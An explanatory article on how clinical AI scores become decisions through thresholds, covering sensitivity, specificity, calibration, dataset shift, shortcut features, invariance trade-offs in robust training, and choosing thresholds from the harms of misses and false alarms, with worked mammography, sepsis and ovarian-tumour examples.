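# Decision thresholds in clinical AI: missed new features, false alarms from irrelevant ones, and how to re-set a threshold safely

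## Scores, thresholds and operating points

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems in medicine work in two steps. A model first reads an image or a patient's record and produces a score, a number that rises with the suspicion of disease. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system then raises an alert, recalls the patient or labels the case positive. Developers and hospitals usually choose the threshold using past data, and it stays the same as patients, diseases, scanners and record systems change. A sick patient may then score below the threshold because their signs of illness were rare in the old data, and a well patient may score above it because of features unrelated to illness. Moving the threshold sometimes fixes these errors, but no threshold will help if the score no longer separates sick patients from well ones.

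### From a score to a recall

Screening mammography, which X-rays the breasts of women without symptoms, provides an example of scoring cases and then applying a threshold. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial product on 600 cases that the British screening service uses to test its own readers. The software marks suspicious spots and scores each from 0 to 100. Each breast takes the score of its highest-scoring spot, and the developer recommends recall at 10 or above.

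One of those breasts contained a 17 mm cancer, visible in only one of the two X-ray views as a distortion of the normal tissue pattern. About nine in ten human readers caught it. The software marked the right spot but scored it 7, three points below the threshold. It also marked a place behind the nipple that few readers, if any, had picked out, and scored that 15, which is above the threshold. The woman comes back for tests because of this second mark, and the case counts as a success when results are counted by breast.

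The 600 cases gave 1,200 breasts, 318 of them with confirmed cancer. At the recommended threshold they divide like this:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 10 or above: recall | 282 | 111 | 393 |
| Score below 10: no recall | 36 | 771 | 807 |
| Total | 318 | 882 | 1,200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Counted by breast, this is 282 of 318, or 88.7%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag, which is 771 of 882, or 87.4%. An operating point is the pair of sensitivity and specificity that a threshold yields in a given population. Usage varies, and Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* applies the term to the threshold itself, which makes it easy to forget that one threshold can yield different pairs in different places.

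Two more quantities come from the top row. The alert rate, which breast screening calls the recall rate, is the share of everyone flagged: 393 of 1,200, or 33%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 282 of 393, or 72%. Both depend on how common the condition is. With π for prevalence,

alert rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

positive predictive value = π × sensitivity ÷ alert rate

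The test's organisers deliberately included a much higher proportion of cancers than screening finds. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) gives 9.0 detected cancers per 1,000 women screened. Among 10,000 women at that rate, the system would flag 80 of the 90 with cancer and 1,247 of the 9,910 without, assuming that the sensitivity and specificity measured per breast also apply per woman. With the same model and threshold, the alert rate drops to 13% and the positive predictive value falls from about 70% to 6%, or about one cancer in every 17 alerts. Both rates would be slightly higher in practice, because the 9.0 leaves out cancers that screening missed.

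Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. When Taib and colleagues lowered it to 4.5, the software recalled 293 of the cancerous breasts, eleven more than before, but specificity fell to about 79%, the level of the average human reader, adding roughly seventy false recalls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random sick person scores higher than a random well one, so it doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The mammography software's AUC was 0.942.

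### Ranking, calibration and the placing of the threshold

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, meaning whether patients with the disease tend to score higher than those without it. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it assigns a 20% risk have the disease. Ranking, calibration and the choice of threshold can each be good while another is poor.

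Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show that a reasonable threshold can become useless while a model's AUC stays the same. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use 10% as the threshold for advanced surgery. In 894 women, the model's AUC was 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the order of the women would not change. But the calibration would be lost. No estimate could exceed 1%, so nobody would reach the 10% threshold and sensitivity would be zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would restore every decision.

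A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking patients. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) give the example of a forecast that assigns everyone the average risk. If 9 women in 1,000 have cancer, it gives every woman a risk of 0.9%. This is exactly right on average, but it doesn't help decide whom to recall, because any threshold recalls either every woman or none.

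A threshold can be wrong even when the other two properties are fine. For example, a rule that keeps the common software default of 0.5 would send home a woman to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 40% chance of cancer. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a benchmark study of pneumonia in children, tested the effect of replacing 0.5 with a threshold chosen on validation data (cases set aside for tuning). With the same models, balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) changed by 0.090 on average.

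A poorly calibrated model can still sort patients correctly at a given threshold. Flores and colleagues note that a model needs to be calibrated only at the threshold itself, so that patients scored above it have a true risk above the intended level and patients scored below it have a lower one. A model that reports 90% for patients whose true risk is 60% is badly calibrated in that range, but it still places them all correctly above a 10% threshold. The right threshold depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms, so neither AUC nor calibration can determine it.

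The distinction matters because the problems need different repairs. A hospital can move a misplaced threshold, and it can recalibrate, which means fitting a new mapping from scores to probabilities without changing the model. Neither helps much when the model ranks patients badly, because a new threshold only moves the cutoff within the same ranking, and ordinary recalibration changes the probabilities without changing the order of the patients.

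### When the data change

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a system was built or tuned on and the data it is now used on. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, written for hospital safety staff, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) called this "distributional shift", a term from general research on AI safety. Their examples included an eye-scan system that worked on images from one machine but not another, and models of acute kidney injury whose false positives increased as the injury became rarer. They also described "insensitivity to impact", which can occur even when the data haven't changed. A system trained only for accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy as equal mistakes, whereas dermatologists over-diagnose doubtful moles out of caution, in effect using a low threshold because a miss could be fatal.

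*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described the problem to practising doctors. Its main example was the University of Michigan Hospital, where the AI committee switched off a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in April 2020. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever meant, and the alert was producing false alarms. Withdrawing the model was probably wise. If fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it used to, the model was ranking patients less accurately, and a higher threshold would have removed correct alerts along with false ones.

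Finlayson and colleagues grouped the causes of shift into technology, population and setting, and behaviour. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) had already provided more specific terms for images, two of which matter most for thresholds. Acquisition shift comes from differences in the scanner, image settings or protocol, and can occur even if the patients are the same. Prevalence shift is a change in how common the condition is, with its appearance unchanged. The paper also describes manifestation shift, in which the disease looks different in the body. According to the paper, nobody can correct for this shift without strong assumptions about what the difference is.

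A Swiss screening programme provides a clear example of what looks like acquisition shift. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine through one commercial product. With a single threshold of 23, the software flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images and 65.7% on Philips images. The women differed little in age or breast density, and the gap in scores remained after adjustment for both. The Philips group had only 35 cancers, so its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%, but the difference in alert rates is based on thousands of images. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 raised sensitivity to 77.1%, still below that of the other machines, so the threshold evidently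 explains only part of the problem.

Prevalence shift works differently. If the sick look as they always did, sensitivity and specificity hold, and whatever depends on frequency moves. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covered 30 medical image classification tasks, found that such shifts can upset calibration, the decision rule and the reported performance figures. The effect on a probability follows from Bayes' rule:

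new odds = old odds × [π_new ÷ (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old ÷ (1 − π_old)]

Suppose a model is well calibrated on a test set like the mammography one, where 26.5% of breasts contain cancer, and it gives an image a 50% probability of cancer. At a screening prevalence of 0.9%, the probability for the same image would be about 2.5%.

Both errors from the beginning now have names. Underreaction means that a relevant feature, often one absent or rare in the old data, fails to bring the score over the threshold, as with the tissue distortion that scored 7. Overreaction means that a clinically irrelevant feature moves the score enough to change the decision: Finlayson and colleagues' supplement to the letter cites a melanoma detector whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the surgeon's ink around the mole. Counts of misses and false alarms will not always reveal either one. The two-by-two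 table above records the distorted breast as a correct recall, although the software underreacted to the cancer and may have overreacted to something harmless. (The spot behind the nipple could conceivably have been a second cancer that nobody biopsied.)

### Why a high AUC cannot vindicate an old threshold

When a hospital considers a system from elsewhere, the figure it is most likely to see is an AUC, perhaps even one measured on its own patients. An AUC does not show whether the old threshold still works. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two chest X-ray models on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), set a threshold for each finding there, and tested the models at Stanford Hospital. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), one model still had an AUC of 0.83 at Stanford, but its sensitivity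 had fallen from 0.424 to 0.008, meaning it detected one of 121 cases. The other model had an AUC of 0.76 and detected none of them.

The NIH labels came from text-mining of radiology reports and the Stanford labels from a consensus of radiologists, so the two sensitivities are not strictly comparable. But noisy labels are unlikely to explain a drop to one in 121. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the second model's sensitivity instead rose from 0.495 to 0.700. Neither change could have been inferred from the AUC.

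The reason is in the definitions. Write S₁ for the score of a random sick patient, S₀ for that of a random well one and t for the threshold. Leaving ties aside,

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀)

sensitivity = P(S₁ ≥ t)

specificity = P(S₀ < t)

If a new scanner lowers everyone's score by the same amount, the comparison between S₁ and S₀ doesn't change, but both scores move relative to t. Even an AUC of 1 is compatible with a sensitivity of zero. Flores and colleagues explain that AUC describes an ideally calibrated version of the score, while the hospital has to use the actual one. A high AUC at a new site indicates that some threshold could perform well there. Finding that threshold requires local cases with known outcomes, and one tuned on other data may not perform as well. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* reports that thresholds chosen using the test answers, which no real user has, beat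 validation-tuned ones by a further 0.083 in balanced accuracy.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British evaluation of Google's mammography system, reports that a trial run at 12 sites revealed a distribution shift that required a new threshold. For a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each of two centres to choose a local threshold, and said it would do the same before clinical use at any centre in the screening programme.

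## How a threshold set on old data produces the two errors

A hospital can correct some changes in a model's scores completely by moving the threshold, and others hardly at all. An invented model is enough to work out which. Its scores for well patients follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores for sick patients follow a bell curve with mean 2 and the same spread. The hospital studied its old data and set the threshold at 1, halfway between the means. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

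sensitivity = Φ(2 − 1) = 84.1%

specificity = Φ(1 − 0) = 84.1%

AUC = Φ(2 ÷ √2) = 0.92

The last line holds because the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one, and the difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with mean 2 and standard deviation √2. Real scores rarely fit bell curves this neatly. Other curves would give different percentages, but they wouldn't change which of the problems described below can be fixed by moving the threshold.

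### A scanner that moves every score

Suppose a new scanner adds 0.5 to every score, whether the patient is sick or well. Sensitivity rises to Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, and specificity falls to Φ(0.5), or 69.1%. If the scanner instead subtracts 0.5, sensitivity is 69.1% and specificity is 93.3%. The AUC stays at 0.92 in both cases. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores, to 1.5 for the first scanner or 0.5 for the second, returns both sensitivity and specificity to 84.1%.

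The ROC curve also doesn't show how much a small shift in the scores changes a threshold's error rates, as Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*. In the bell-curve model, adding 0.1 to every score lowers specificity by about three percentage points. If the same model reported its scores on a scale ten times smaller, with the threshold at 0.1, its ROC curve would be the same, but adding 0.1 to every score would lower specificity to 50%. Roberts and colleagues want developers to publish, alongside the AUC, how much sensitivity and specificity at fixed thresholds change from one dataset to another.

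Real scanners may do more than add a constant. In the Swiss mammograms, a lower threshold for Philips images recovered only part of the missing sensitivity.

### A form of disease the model does not register

If the scanner stays the same but a fifth of the sick patients have a new form of the disease, which the model scores just as it scores healthy patients, sensitivity falls from 84.1% to about 70.5% (0.8 × 84.1% + 0.2 × 15.9%). Specificity doesn't change, and the AUC drops to 0.84.

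The hospital can get its 84% sensitivity back by lowering the threshold to about 0.30, but specificity then falls to about 62%. Most of the gain in sensitivity also comes from patients with the old form rather than the new one. At 0.30 the system flags 95.5% of patients with the old form but only 38% of those with the new one. It flags well patients at the same 38% rate, so it detects the new form no better than random selection would.

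This is the extreme case. If the new form scored 1 on average instead of 0, the old threshold would catch half of those patients, and lowering it would catch more of them faster than it added false alarms. How well a threshold can detect a new kind of patient depends on how much the score responds to their illness.

### A mark that has nothing to do with illness

For the opposite error, a false alarm, suppose a tenth of well patients carry an irrelevant mark, such as the surgeon's ink that misled the melanoma detector, and that it adds 1 to their scores. Specificity is then 50% for these patients and 80.7% for all well patients. To restore overall specificity to 84.1%, the hospital has to raise the threshold to about 1.14. That lowers sensitivity for patients without the mark to about 80.5%, but it only reduces the marked well patients' chance of a false alarm from 50% to 44%.

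If staff record the mark, a better repair is to subtract 1 from the marked scores, provided that the mark adds the same amount in the sick and the well. The new form of disease cannot be corrected this way, because staff would first need to know which patients have it, and the model fails to make that diagnosis.

An irrelevant mark can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If some sick patients had the mark too, the system would flag 97.7% of them, and an ordinary test of the system would count each of those flags as a success.

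### The same errors in patients

Percentages make these changes look more alike than they are. The table shows what happens to 10,000 patients when 1% of them are sick, assuming that none of the sick carry the mark. (A change in prevalence would alter the counts without moving either curve, and calls for a separate correction.)

| Situation | Threshold | Sick flagged, of 100 | Sick missed | Well flagged, of 9,900 | All alerts |
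|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,655 |
| Scanner adds 0.5 | 1 | 93 | 7 | 3,055 | 3,148 |
| Scanner subtracts 0.5 | 1 | 69 | 31 | 661 | 730 |
| New form of disease | 1 | 70 | 30 | 1,571 | 1,641 |
| New form, threshold lowered | 0.30 | 84 | 16 | 3,783 | 3,867 |
| Irrelevant mark | 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,909 | 1,993 |
| Irrelevant mark, threshold raised | 1.14 | 81 | 19 | 1,573 | 1,654 |

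The new form of disease nearly doubles the number of missed patients, from 16 to 30, but total alerts fall by less than 1%, so anyone who watched only the alert rate would not detect the problem. A scanner that subtracts 0.5 causes almost the same number of misses but also cuts alerts by more than half, which somebody would probably notice.

Lowering the threshold to catch the new form finds 14 more sick patients but also causes 2,212 more false alarms. Nine of the 14 have the old form. The system catches about eight of the 20 patients with the new form, up from about three.

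### Why training produces such scores

Developers usually train a classifier by reducing its cross-entropy loss, which for each training case is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss depends only on the old cases and their labels. If ink happens to accompany melanoma in the old photographs, relying on the ink lowers the loss just as relying on the mole does. A sign that never appears in the old data doesn't affect the loss, so training leaves the model's response to that sign to chance.

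Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, reports a clear example. The system, MedROAD V3, estimates every five minutes whether a patient in cardiac intensive care is about to deteriorate. Two of its 86 inputs describe the patient's medicines: how many are active and whether a drip is running. The training extract had no prescription records, so both inputs were zero in all 1.75 million training windows, whereas a live hospital feed would supply real values. One part of the system uses decision trees, which never split on a column that doesn't vary, so it would ignore the new information. The other two parts are neural networks. They have weights for these inputs, but the weights were never fitted to any value other than zero, so a real value could change the score unpredictably. The same gap in the data could therefore make the trees miss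 a sign and the networks react spuriously. Boulanger's software now holds both inputs at zero until someone retrains the model on real prescriptions.

A model can favor a shortcut even when the signs it should use are present in the data. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* for a small two-layer neural network trained by the standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each input is a long row of plus and minus ones. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry, the shortcut, matches the label in nearly all the training cases.

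The network learns the third entry first, and its reliance on it grows exponentially. Soon it classifies most cases correctly with high confidence, so the loss is too small to drive much further learning, and the true rule stays suppressed. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained the network on about as many examples as it would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. As the rows get longer, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees.

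The proof assumes an extreme shortcut, whose exceptions become vanishingly rare as the rows get longer. When exceptions remain a fixed share of cases, early evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, while retaining the shortcut. The exceptions (melanomas without ink and harmless moles with ink) are therefore the most valuable training cases for a clinical developer.

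Fragile features also help a model classify correctly, at least on the old data. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) altered medical images too slightly for a person to notice, until a trained network assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong class. They labelled the images with those wrong classes and trained a new network on them. To a specialist, these would look like ordinary images with nonsense labels. Yet the new network scored 81.6% balanced accuracy for pneumonia on unaltered, correctly labelled chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. It must have learned from patterns that people can't see.

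Discouraging such patterns can lower a network's score on clean images. On retinal scans, an ordinary network scored 82.9% on clean test images and 27.7% on images with added noise, blur or altered contrast. A network that Mouton and colleagues trained to resist tiny alterations scored 72.6% on the clean images and 60.9% on the corrupted ones. A developer who picks the model with the best score on old data will pick the ordinary network. The images were only 32 pixels square and the corruptions were artificial, so the size of the gap may differ on scans from working scanners.

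It isn't always clear which features count as shortcuts. In MedROAD V3, 29 of the inputs record how staff documented and managed a patient, including which measurements are missing, and none of the 29 measures the patient's body. These inputs alone give an AUC of 0.767, against 0.815 for the full set. Staff order a lactate test when they are worried, so the score may partly reflect what they already suspect. But sicker patients also get more tests for good reasons, and Boulanger concludes that the data are not enough to separate the two explanations. Removing all 29 inputs lowers the AUC by only 0.007, and Boulanger would run a prospective trial without them.

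### Excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity

Machine-learning theory has its own names for the two errors. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines them by comparing a model with an "oracle", meaning whoever or whatever knows the right answer. In the definitions, D(x) is the model's decision on an image x, o(x) is the correct label, and Δ is a change to the image.

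excessive sensitivity: D(x + Δ) ≠ D(x), although o(x + Δ) = o(x)

excessive invariance: D(x + Δ) = D(x), although o(x + Δ) ≠ o(x)

Overreaction is a clinical form of excessive sensitivity, and underreaction is a clinical form of excessive invariance. In a system with a threshold, a decision can fail to change because the score rose too little, in which case a lower threshold can help, or because the score did not move at all.

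Jacobsen and colleagues showed that a classifier's score can stay the same while the image changes into something else. They built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers without losing any information, uses one number per class to decide, and ignores the rest. They then combined the deciding numbers from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image but produced exactly the same output as the first, across all 1,000 categories of a standard photograph collection. The network was no less accurate than ordinary ones of the time, and a similar attack on a conventional network gave the same kind of result. A second classifier, trained only on the ignored numbers, named the class more accurately than the original, which shows that those numbers held evidence the original decision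 didn't use.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" argues that the cross-entropy loss gives a network no reason to use every sign of a class once a few signs predict the labels. In one test, each image of a handwritten digit included an added pixel whose position revealed the correct label. A standard network made no errors with the pixel present, but its error rate was 74% when the pixel was removed, although the digits were unchanged. In another test, background textures revealed the label, and shuffling them produced an error rate of 88%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. The same training produced both errors, since the networks overreacted to the added feature and underreacted to the digit.

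Their remedy starts from an identity in information theory. Let z_s be the numbers the network uses, z_n the ones it ignores, y the label, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Ordinary training optimises only the first term on the right. Jacobsen and colleagues added a second classifier, trained to predict the label from z_n, and penalised the network whenever that classifier succeeded. They proved that z_s then keeps all the label information in the original images even after the data shift, under three conditions: z_n contains no label information in the old data, the shift does not add any to z_n, and combining z_s and z_n gives no label information beyond what each gives separately. In the invertible network, the new loss cut the error from 57% to 35% when the pixel was removed and from 74%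 to 60% when the textures were shuffled.

That helps against shortcuts, but it offers no guarantee for a new form of disease. If a sign that meant nothing in the old data now indicates illness, the ignored numbers become more informative, which breaks the second condition.

### Whether curing one error worsens the other

Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training a model to ignore small changes, a natural response to overreaction, can make underreaction worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

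Developers generally measure how small a change is by a simple distance between pixel values, which matches human judgement badly. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same measured size to the original, and the noise was imperceptible. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would give an image a different correct label. If developers train a model to ignore changes up to some size below ε*, larger but harmless changes can still flip its decision. Raising the limit above ε* makes the model ignore at least one change that matters. When the distance does not reflect which changes matter, no single setting prevents both errors. A perfect distance would allow one setting to prevent both, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could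 classify each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

They tested the argument on handwritten digits, altering images within a fixed limit per pixel and asking 40 people what they saw. On the automatically altered images that people now read as a different digit, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while networks built to resist alterations agreed 8% to 27% of the time. One model came with a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy under any alteration within the limit, but it agreed with people on only 12% of 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand. The proof was correct under its assumption that alterations within the limit never change the right answer, but these alterations changed the digit people saw.

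According to Tramèr and colleagues, ordinary testing missed the fault because a model can be this rigid and still fit its training data only if those data leave out the awkward cases between classes. Tidying a dataset also makes weak clues look strong. The number of bright pixels should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in this collection it predicts 8s fairly well, even under heavy noise. Rotating and shifting the training images made the networks agree with people more often, though networks trained to resist large alterations still did worse than an undefended one.

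Later work supports the finding and narrows it. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a digit-recognition network to resist meaningless alterations, and its accuracy on meaningful ones fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds gave 79.0% accuracy on meaningless alterations and 71.0% on meaningful ones, which is a better compromise but still below the original 80.0%. They also found that Tramèr and colleagues' automatic method often mislabels the images it makes. This matters for anyone who trains on those images, but less for the original results, which relied on human labels.

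The problem also occurs in standard networks that classify photographs. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started with a photograph of a goose and changed it step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier, choosing each step to keep the network's confidence almost unchanged. The final picture is plainly a dog, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence.

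A result from a non-clinical task is useful to anyone buying a "robust" clinical model. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) trained neural networks to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a group of points, a task where a computer can check every answer. Attaching extra points through one link never changes the right answer for the original links, but attaching them through two can. Training the model to ignore one-link attachments cut its false changes from 2.91% of cases to between 0.52% and 2.02%, but its response to two-link attachments that did change the answer also fell, from 97.6% to between 66% and 79%.

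Dong and Qin would have missed the damage if they had changed the answer only by altering the cost of an existing link, because the response to that change stayed near 99.5%. The loss appeared only when the meaningful change resembled the changes that the model had learned to ignore. By that logic, a vendor who has trained a model to disregard scanner noise should test it on faint lesions that look like noise, because a good result on obvious tumours would prove little.

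Dong and Qin also showed that the trade-off can be avoided. They split each problem into parts that cannot affect one another and ran the ordinary model on each part separately. False changes fell to zero, and the response to two-link attachments stayed at 98.1%. This worked because a mathematical rule identifies exactly which parts are irrelevant. Medicine seldom has such a rule, although it may for some irrelevant features, such as a text label burned into the corner of an X-ray.

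These experiments show that a model with excellent test results can have either fault, or both. Most of them used deliberately constructed inputs, such as geese that turn into terriers, so they don't show how often a hospital's patients will trigger these faults. Measuring that requires tests on real clinical models, one kind for unfamiliar illness and another for irrelevant features.

### A threshold that failed alone

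Sometimes the score is fine and only the threshold is wrong. On 5,049 patients whose data Boulanger had held back from training, MedROAD V3 had an AUC of 0.816, and its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.001. But at the system's alert threshold of 0.72, its F1 score was 0.078. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so 1 is perfect and a low value for either measure lowers it.

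The problem here was low sensitivity. In the test where Boulanger first measured it, only 621 of 160,748 five-minute windows reached the 0.72 threshold. The system caught 4.3% of the windows that preceded a deterioration and 12.9% of the intensive-care stays in which one occurred. With a per-window sensitivity of 4.3%, F1 could not have exceeded 0.082 even if every alert had been correct.

The reason is that, once the score is a calibrated probability, a threshold of 0.72 requires a 72% chance of deterioration within 12 hours, and hardly any patient looks that ill that far ahead. About 4.4% of windows precede a deterioration in that time. The configuration file described 0.72 as the value that maximised F1, but Boulanger found that nobody had fitted it to any group of patients. This differs from the scanner example, where a good threshold became outdated, but a hospital that inherits a threshold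 without checking it is in the same position either way.

The threshold chosen from the held-out scores was 0.153. At that threshold, with the model and its probabilities unchanged, the system caught 35.2% of the windows that preceded a deterioration, and 27.9% of its alerts were correct, for an F1 of about 0.31.

Boulanger argues that a threshold isn't portable even if the model is well calibrated and a 15% risk means the same thing everywhere, because the best cutoff also depends on how common deterioration is locally, how the scores are spread, and how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Calibration can also worsen over time. Boulanger trained the system on earlier years of admissions to one Boston hospital and applied it unchanged to the most recent ones. The AUC was 0.817, as good as after refitting the final stage on the new patients, but the average calibration error was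 0.019, compared with practically zero after refitting.

A hospital that inherited the 0.72 threshold would have found nothing wrong with the ranking or the probabilities, but its system would rarely have alerted. Boulanger considers this the failure least likely to be noticed. A threshold of 0.153 is right only if the goal is to maximize F1. To catch 90% of the windows that precede a deterioration, the threshold would have to drop to 0.023, with roughly twelve alerts for every correct one.

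## Choosing the first operating point

MedROAD V3's threshold of 0.72 suited no group of patients because nobody had chosen it for any particular group. To choose a threshold, a hospital has to make five decisions, each of which narrows the options for the next: what staff will do when an alert appears, how much harm each kind of error causes given that response, how many alerts staff can handle, which past patients to tune the threshold on, and which rule to use to calculate the threshold from the other four decisions.

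### From harms to a threshold

Choosing a threshold starts with the action an alarm will trigger, because that action determines the harms. A false alarm that leads to another scan is a nuisance, while one that leads to major surgery can injure the patient. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues complain in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (2019) that developers often skip this step and pick whatever threshold optimises a statistic on one dataset.

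If the score is a calibrated probability, the harms alone fix the threshold. Let p be a patient's probability of disease, H_FP the harm of a false positive and H_FN the harm of a false negative. Flagging the patient causes an average harm of (1 − p) × H_FP, and not flagging causes p × H_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

p × H_FN ≥ (1 − p) × H_FP

which rearranges to

p ≥ H_FP ÷ (H_FP + H_FN)

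If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Among ten patients with that risk, one is sick and nine are well, so the two harms balance. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it.

H_FN is the extra harm of missing a disease compared with catching it, since some patients do badly either way. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Wynants and colleagues estimate that death or severe complications follow 95% of missed cancers, 15% of detected cancers and 5% of unnecessary operations on benign tumours. H_FN is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and H_FP is 5, which gives a threshold of 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

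They also report the model's sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds for a group of patients, 41% of whom had cancer. The table below applies those figures to 1,000 such women. Its last column counts deaths and severe complications beyond those that would occur if every woman were sorted correctly.

| Threshold | Cancers missed, of 410 | Needless operations, of 590 | Extra deaths or severe complications |
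|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (from the harms) | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 10% | 12 | 177 | 19 |
| 20% | 29 | 118 | 29 |
| 31% (fewest errors) | 49 | 89 | 44 |
| 41% (the prevalence) | 70 | 71 | 59 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 82 |

The threshold that produces the fewest errors causes more than twice as much harm as the one derived from the harms of each type of error. The difference between thresholds of 6% and 10% is too small to matter, which is reassuring because nobody knows these harms precisely. When Van Calster and colleagues discussed ADNEX with clinicians from several countries, the clinicians considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 needless operations for each cancer found, and a 40% threshold means accepting three for every two cancers. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for the highest and lowest number of false positives they would tolerate per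 true positive, then reporting the model's results across that range.

The formula fails if the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model reports 10% for patients whose true risk is 3%. A hospital that sets its threshold at 10%, intending to accept nine false alarms per sick patient, then accepts about 32 among patients at that threshold. ADNEX may have been slightly miscalibrated in these patients. A perfectly calibrated model makes the fewest errors at a threshold of 50%, but ADNEX made its fewest at 31%, so its estimates probably ran low in that range. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, warn that developers pay little attention to calibration, although poor calibration can harm patients.

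A well-chosen threshold also doesn't prove that the model is worth using. Decision curve analysis, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes, tests this with a quantity called net benefit. For N patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.378, based on the figures in the table, compared with 0.344 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The difference is equivalent to finding 34 more cancers per 1,000 women with no increase in unnecessary operations.

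### The Youden index

Many developers maximise the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1) instead of weighing harms explicitly, but the index itself contains a judgement about harm. Flagging one more person with risk p raises expected sensitivity in proportion to p ÷ π, where π is the prevalence, and lowers expected specificity in proportion to (1 − p) ÷ (1 − π). The gain exceeds the loss only when p is greater than π, so the Youden threshold for a calibrated model is the prevalence.

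Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that the Youden index treats a miss as (1 − π) ÷ π times as harmful as a false alarm, where π is the proportion of cases with the disease. That ratio is 110 in breast screening, with 9 cancers per 1,000 women, and 2.8 in the mammography test set where 26.5% of breasts had cancer. In an example Smits invented, 120 people take a test with three possible thresholds. If both errors are equally harmful, the highest threshold is best when a quarter of the people are ill, and the middle one is best when three quarters are. The Youden index picks the middle one both times. Smits points out that an oncologist is unlikely to care less about a missed lung cancer in a man than in a woman just because men get it more often.

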